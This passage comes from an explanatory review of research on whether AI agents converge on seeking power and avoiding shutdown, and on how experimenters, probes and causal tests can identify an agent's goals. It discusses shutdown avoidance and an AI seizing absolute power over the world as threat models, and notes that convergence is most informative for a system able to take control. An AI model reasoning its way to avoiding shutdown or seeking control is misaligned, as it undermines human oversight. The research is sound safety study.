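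Thorstad expects broader training to make such extreme errors less likely. To illustrate this, he asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, or collect keys without opening chests. It rejected both ideas. The model could recognise a bad plan, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system will act. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested often picked up useless keys, but this barely reduced how often it reached its goal, which fits Thorstad's view that the errors are usually small.

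The count also depends on which outcomes we treat as different. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which an agent can wander through but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the fork, we can replace the dead end with nine sheep-counting rooms. Nine of the twelve end states are then on the left, so the agent goes left 75% of the time.

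Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case power-seeking has an easy remedy. Or they can say, more plausibly, that an intelligent agent would value all the sheep-counting rooms about equally. If it treats them as one outcome, the chance of going left drops back to 25%. But then we can no longer count states to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

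The same adjustment can weaken the original prediction. If the agent sees no difference between rooms A, B and C, going right is best only half the time. A reader of *Instrumental Convergence?* argued more generally that agents will probably value similar worlds similarly, contrary to Gallow's assumption that their values are independent. The reader added that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that actual training produces. This objection applies to Gallow's calculations as well as the defenders'. Gallow defended random sampling as a charitable reading of the claim that a superintelligent agent's desires will probably favour seeking power, given that intelligence is supposed to be compatible with any goal. He asked critics to propose a better distribution.

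### Whether power means the same thing for every goal

Turner and colleagues say that an agent seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad notes that an agent could do this to save the whales or benefit humanity. Many people who fear "power-seeking" AI are instead thinking of control over other people.

Gallow observes that if power means the ability to pursue your own goals without any downside, then power is trivially useful, but we can't recognise it without knowing the goals. If power means having more options, we can recognise it more easily, but it isn't always useful. For example, a longer menu takes longer to read, and having more options than other people can cause resentment. A related difficulty, according to *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, is that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means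 to promote a goal.

Tarsney looks for a definition that doesn't mention the agent's goals but still predicts its choices. He describes a situation by the lotteries available in it, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. He then considers an agent with a random utility function. No outcome is favoured in advance, no range of utilities is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a choice between two situations, one of which gives more power:

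- Weak convergence means that the agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less.
- Strict convergence means that it is more likely to choose more power.
- Absolute convergence means that it chooses more power with probability 1.

Tarsney offers four definitions of power and proves how strongly agents converge on each.

| Definition | X gives more power than Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
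| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | strict |
| Interiority | all of Y's lotteries lie inside X's range, with room to move in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | weak |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | strict |

The hub doesn't include the dead end, since an agent at the hub can no longer get there. Only permuted inclusion ranks the hub higher, because swapping the labels of the dead end and room A makes the dead end one of the hub's options. The proofs for both permuted definitions assume that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. The prediction fails because giving the dead end a weight of 0.9 breaks that assumption.

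The results for the first two definitions don't depend on that assumption. Suppose we add a door from the hub to the dead end, so that going right offers everything that going left does. An agent whose goal is the dead end can then go either way and get the same reward. If it chooses between them with equal probability, and the dead end still has a weight of 0.9, the chance of going right is 0.1 + 0.45, or 55%. No choice of weights can bring this below 50%. However, if the detour reduces the agent's reward at all, agents whose goal is the dead end go straight there, and the chance of going right falls back to 10%.

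Interiority gives an even firmer prediction. Suppose an agent must choose between two steering systems for reaching the four end states. The first takes it to the end state it wants 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. For the second, the figures are 40% and 20%. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the end states prefers the first system, including those that want the dead end.

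Tarsney uses inclusion to defend the claim that most agents want to survive. Survival usually preserves the only option a dead agent has, doing nothing, and adds others. Free information has a similar advantage, since an agent can always ignore it. But he acknowledges that real choices rarely fit either of the first two definitions exactly, because most actions rule out some option that another action would have kept.

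He also proves that no definition can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will choose. His proof works for the fork's four end states. With one option, the agent rules out any one end state and has an equal chance of reaching each of the other three. With the other, it chooses one end state to reach with probability 1/2 and reaches each of the others with probability 1/6.

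| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any end state but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one end state | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the option that protects it from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers the option with a better chance of the best. If we draw the four utilities uniformly and independently, an agent is equally likely to prefer either option. To predict its choice here, we need to know whether it is easy to please, but not which end state it likes best.

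Power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that cares only about outcomes, nothing is better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. In the fork, the extra door gives the hub absolute power over the four end states. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence is more informative about an AI system with a good chance of taking control of the world than about one among many rivals, which would face great risks in seeking power and might lose a quiet life. An agent may still decline absolute power if the downsides are large or it already expects to get most of what it wants.

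One person's power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney describes a group ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each defer to any suggestion from the others. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. If they stopped deferring, someone who wanted mushrooms and green peppers would still have no reason to overrule the others, but someone who wanted anchovies would.

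## Experiments that can tell one goal from another

An agent in the fork that always goes right and then to room A has shown that it likes no other end state better. Suppose it ranks the four end states strictly and makes no mistakes, and that all 24 possible rankings are equally likely. The first run rules out the 18 rankings that don't put A first, which provides 2 of the 4.585 bits needed to identify the full ranking. More runs would add nothing, because the agent would go to A under all six remaining rankings. If someone locks A, the next run shows which end state comes second and adds 1.585 bits. If that end state is closed off too, one more run adds the remaining 1 bit.

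The observer therefore has to see the agent in a situation where the candidate goals recommend different actions.

### Closing doors in the fork

The table gives six explanations for why an agent goes right and then to A, and what each predicts if we change the fork. An agent that tries a locked door stays in the hub, which is worth nothing to it unless it values being there. The new door leads straight from the start to A, saving one move.

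| Explanation | A locked | All rooms locked | New door to A | Left and right swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only A | no preference | no preference | new door | left, then A |
| Values A, B, C and the dead end at 1, 0.95, 0.4 and 0 | right, then B | no preference | new door | left, then A |
| Wants any room | right, then B or C | no preference | new door | left |
| Wants to be at the hub | right, then tries A | right | right | left |
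| Wants a choice of rooms | right | no preference | right | left |
| Has a habit of going right and trying A | right, then tries A | right | right | right |

No single change separates all six. An agent that wants to be at the hub has a reason to push at a locked door, because failing to open it keeps the agent there. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent with a habit in the first three tests, and only swapping left and right distinguishes the two.

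"No preference" is also a weak prediction, because an agent that wants only A may do anything once A is locked. It might go right and into B, as an agent with B as its second choice would. The observer therefore needs several runs to tell a preference from a coincidence. The agent must also know that A is locked, because otherwise it will go right and try A whether it has a goal or a habit.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest also calculating MEG in the altered environments of tests like these, which can make a goal-directedness score more informative. In the unaltered fork, "only A" and the rewards of 1, 0.95, 0.4 and 0 both score 1.79 for an agent that goes to A. Suppose the agent goes to B when A is locked. "Only A" scores zero in the locked fork, where it predicts nothing, while the other rewards score another 1.79. This breaks the tie, with totals of 1.79 for "only A" and 3.58 for the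 other rewards.

### What a free choice of environments can settle

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity about a reward according to whether an experiment could remove it. Representational unidentifiability is their term for the part that no experiment can remove. It includes the choice of units and zero point, and the fact that a constant reward fits any behaviour. The rest, which they call experimental unidentifiability, remains only because the agent hasn't yet faced a choice that would reveal the difference.

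In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, somewhat less. If some shortest paths to x pass through y, the agent can visit y without lengthening its trip, so its behaviour looks the same for many values of y. The experimenter can narrow down y's value by moving the walls. Suppose the agent now chooses y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If it stays wherever it arrives and its discount factor is 0.9, then y must be worth at least 0.9⁷ (about 48%) as much as x.

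Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can find any non-constant reward function this way, except for its units and zero point. Their method has two stages.

- To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other member of the pair. Each choice eliminates one candidate, and all the pairs can go into one experiment, so the number of candidates halves each time. The same procedure finds the worst state.
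- To measure any other state, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent prefers to stay, the next gamble is more generous, and if it prefers the gamble, the next one is less generous. Each answer halves the range of possible values.

In the fork, the first experiment could pair A with B and C with the dead end. The agent chooses A and C. The second experiment pairs A with C and B with the dead end, which shows that A is best and the dead end worst. The experimenter then offers the agent in B a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of the dead end. The agent prefers to stay in B, so the next gamble gives a 75% chance of A, and so on. After five such experiments, B must be worth between 0.938 and 0.969. The same five experiments can also show that C is worth between 0.375 and 0.406. These seven experiments distinguish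 rewards that no number of runs in the original fork could distinguish.

The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With a million states, 47 experiments are enough to place every reward within a range of 0.01. But each experiment requires the agent's complete policy, including its choice in each of the million states.

Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who, more realistically, can choose only from a fixed list of environments. At each step, their procedure picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most rewards however the agent responds. It needs more experiments than the best possible plan, but only by a logarithmic factor. They tested the idea on a 10-by-10 grid in which the experimenter could build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best method they tried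 was wrong by more than 5 on some square, so it could hardly tell the square worth 10 from those worth 1.

All of this assumes that the agent is optimal in every environment, knows how each new environment works and keeps the same reward throughout. It also assumes that the experimenter knows how the environments work. Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

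Near-optimality alone weakens the result, since an agent that only has to come within 0.1 of the best total reward may choose either A or B if they differ by 0.05. If that margin is fixed, the experimenter can make the agent keep its choice for ten rounds. The difference then grows to 0.5, so the agent has to choose the better option to stay within the margin. This doesn't help if the margin grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

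### Watching several agents with the same goal

An observer who can't rearrange the environment may still find agents with the same goal in different circumstances. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) work out when observing two such agents is enough to identify the goal. Their agents are noisy in a known way, much like the Boltzmann-rational agents that Skalse and colleagues studied. Because of potential shaping, observing only one of these agents leaves one number per state undetermined, which is the state's value.

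A second agent with the same reward adds constraints, because both sets of values must now lead to the same reward. Let I be the identity matrix, γ₁ and γ₂ the two agents' discount factors, and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ the tables of probabilities for action a in their environments. Put I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, and stack these pairs for all the actions. With |S| states, there are 2|S| unknown values, and the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when

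rank = 2|S| − 1.

The one missing dimension is the constant that nobody can ever determine.

The two agents can even share an environment if one is more patient than the other. In that case, when the outcome of every action is certain, we can link two states whenever the agent can move to either one from the same state. The reward is identifiable if these links connect all the states, directly or through other states.

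The fork fails this test if we allow rewards anywhere and let the agent stay in its end state forever. The choice at the start links the hub to the dead end, and the choice at the hub links the three rooms, but nothing links these two groups to each other or to the start. Letting an agent in room A choose between staying, returning to the hub and returning to the start would link them all, so a small change to the environment can matter more than a large amount of data.

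Some differences between rewards can't be detected however many agents we watch. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if part of the state changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. If the weather is part of the state, an agent that enjoys sunshine may behave exactly like one that doesn't, because neither can change the weather. The ambiguity matters only if the agent gains control of the weather. An experimenter with the unlimited powers that Amin and Singh assume could give it that control and see what it chose, but most experimenters could not.

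An observer may not need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that explains two agents' behaviour also produces optimal behaviour in a particular third environment. Their results still require the agents to share a reward, which is a strong assumption about two people, though a more reasonable one about two copies of the same AI model.

### Changing what actions do

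Swapping left and right in the fork showed whether the agent had a goal or merely a habit. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water well, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

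In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of an icy row of three squares and chooses to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If the experimenter makes the left square the likely place for cheese, a mouse that wants cheese learns to choose left. If the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice sends the mouse the wrong way three times in four, the mouse should also learn to choose left, because that usually takes it to the right.

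The mouse responds to changes in the ice and in the location of the cheese, so both matter to it. To find out which it values for its own sake, the experimenter cuts the link between them, for example by delivering cheese at random wherever the mouse goes. A mouse that wants cheese then has no reason to adjust to the ice, but a mouse that likes the right-hand square still does.

The same test works for the hub. The experimenter locks all three rooms, so that the hub leads nowhere, and then swaps left and right. An agent that values the hub for its own sake follows it to the left. An agent that wanted the rooms has no reason to follow it, and one acting from habit keeps turning right. The test can separate means from ends even where MacDermott and colleagues' theorem on pseudo-terminal goals prevents MEG from scoring the end above the means.

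Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right decisions and goals, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. The agents must know about every change and respond optimally to it. When two policies are equally good, an agent must always break the tie in the same way, since otherwise it might switch for no reason and appear to care about something it doesn't. The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way.

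The answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the mouse wants cheese but the model leaves cheese out, the mouse's position will appear to be its final goal. In the fork, an experimenter who doesn't record what is in the rooms will conclude that the agent values the rooms themselves. The test can therefore show that one thing in the model is a means to another, but it can't rule out that the apparent end is a means to something outside the model.

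Whether a system is an agent also depends on whether the process that made it counts as part of the system. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

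MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition treats some variables as "mechanisms", the rules by which other variables behave, without explaining what makes something a mechanism. The same mouse can count as an agent in one version of the model and not in another. This makes the definition hard to apply to language models. A language model with fixed weights can change its route after reading a description of a new maze, but whether it has adapted its policy depends on whether we treat the description as an ordinary input or as a change in the rules.

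### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues came close to running this test on a real system in their grid experiments. They gave GPT-OSS-20B the whole grid as text, and the model chose one move at a time, up to a limit of 30. The instructions explained the key and door symbols, and the model picked up the key just by entering its square.

| Grid | Runs in which it took the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
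|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% |
| Door removed, key useless | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| The same two routes, no key | – | 75.5% |

With the door removed, the key no longer helps the model reach the goal, so the 17% of runs in which it still took the key need an explanation.

In the grid without a door, only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. In an open grid, roughly half of all random moves would bring the model closer to any given square. The key appears to have influenced the model's mistakes without causing many of them.

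The grid with two equal routes is a more sensitive test, because taking the key there doesn't lengthen the route. A model that chose between the routes at random would take the key in at least 67.3% of runs in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. But the model might have preferred that route even without a key, and the published table doesn't give the share of control runs that followed it. Arghal and colleagues found that rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to performance, which is slight evidence against a general preference for one side. The drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% could easily be chance.

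These results rule out a perfect agent that values the key even slightly, since it would always take a free key. A noisy agent that values the key weakly could still produce them. If we treat each run as a single Boltzmann choice between two routes, we would expect both the 67.3% and the 17% from an agent that values the key about a third as much as avoiding the detour.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in its instructions. Going to the key would then be more like a habit. The model might also wrongly believe that the key could be useful, in which case it is still pursuing the original goal.

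Further tests could separate these explanations. If the model associates keys with progress, replacing the key with a pebble that does the same thing should weaken the effect. If it has misunderstood the rules, telling it that the key opens nothing should remove the effect. If it values the key, the effect should persist after both changes, and the model should adapt when the experimenter changes how its moves work. It should also take the key less often as the detour gets longer, although this might also happen if the key were only a distraction.

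On the present evidence, "distraction" seems the best description. If the model had another goal, it was a weak one, because the model abandoned it in five out of six runs when a short detour was needed. The model also nearly always reached the square it had been told to reach.

### Looking inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small networks meant to read information from a model's internal activity. One probe predicted the contents of each square of the grid. It was right about 75% of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 60% afterwards. It usually placed the model and the goal square within two steps of their true positions but located the walls poorly.

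This can help explain failures, because a wrong turn may be sensible for an agent with a wrong map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the map the probe recovered. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the recovered map did (about 87% against 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurred map to one exact position for the model and one for the goal.

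Another probe was meant to read the model's plan. It predicted the model's next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before. Its best accuracy in predicting five moves in a row was 7.3%, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

The probes don't settle the question about the key. Arghal and colleagues trained them on grids with a single goal, and the map probe could label a square as the agent, goal, wall, open space or padding, but not as a key. A probe trained on grids with keys could test whether the model represents a useless key the same way it represents a goal square.

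Even then, finding a representation wouldn't prove that it guides behaviour. A stronger test is to alter the representation and see whether the model heads somewhere else. In early attempts, changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, and only at the positions that described the grid or came just before the model gave its move.

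*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives reasons to doubt that probes could identify goals in general. Two systems may pursue the same goal through completely different internal mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese even though its brain represents only something yellow.

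Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two artificial sorting tasks. Probes of the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. This shows that goals can be hard to read from weights, but is weak evidence against probing in general. Arghal and colleagues used a model's activity while it worked on a particular grid to roughly locate the goal square, which is much easier to find.

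### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a system that acts on a causal model of the world and always chooses the action that is best according to that model. They assume the model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in the environment where we have watched it. In other environments, the system may have to fill gaps in its model, and we can't see how it has filled them.

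They illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the environment we have observed, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. All of them do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The AI then moves to a clinic where a second drug gives every patient that level of blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment at that level. As far as the AI's past behaviour shows, it could believe that treatment 1 will help anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%. One possible model gives 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, while another gives 40% and 80%. Both fit everything we have observed, but treatment 1 is better under the first model and treatment 0 is better under the second.

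We can rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. If 90% of the observed patients had already had that level of blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 90% to 100% for treatment 1 and 45% to 55% for treatment 0. We could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the AI in several relevant environments narrows these ranges. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, we can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour.

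The main results assume that we can observe what the AI is trying to maximise. If it has learned a substitute goal, the limits widen. Suppose at least 90% of patients who do well by our measure also do well by the AI's. In the original example, we then know only that the AI won't prefer treatment 0 by more than 0.64, compared with 0.4 when we knew its goal. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, we can't infer any limit on what it might do from its behaviour.

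This is consistent with Amin and Singh's positive result. They let the experimenter run the agent in the new environment and assume that the agent understands that environment, whereas Bellot and colleagues ask what we can predict before running it. The difference matters when the new environment is too dangerous to try. It also means that the tests in the fork always test a goal and a belief together. If an agent tries A after we have locked it, the agent may be acting from habit or may think that the door is open.

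### How finely to describe a goal

Even a successful experiment can leave open how to describe the goal it finds. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that particular piece or would accept a replacement, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. It might want one ingredient of the cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition like these to the description of the goal, and they think that definitions precise enough to settle the matter are impractical outside simple examples.

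Experiments can answer many of these questions individually. If we replace the cheese with another piece and the mouse still runs to it, the mouse didn't want only the original piece. If we separate the cheese into its ingredients, we can see which one the mouse goes for. But each answer allows a more detailed question, and no finite series of tests rules out every further condition. Even after we show that the agent in the fork wants A because of the cheese inside, we can still ask whether it would want a different cheese.

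Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations, but they accept that existing measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. That concession addresses much of the practical worry, because an observer who needs to know where the agent will go when A is locked can lock A and watch, without first deciding whether the agent would still want A if someone painted the door green.
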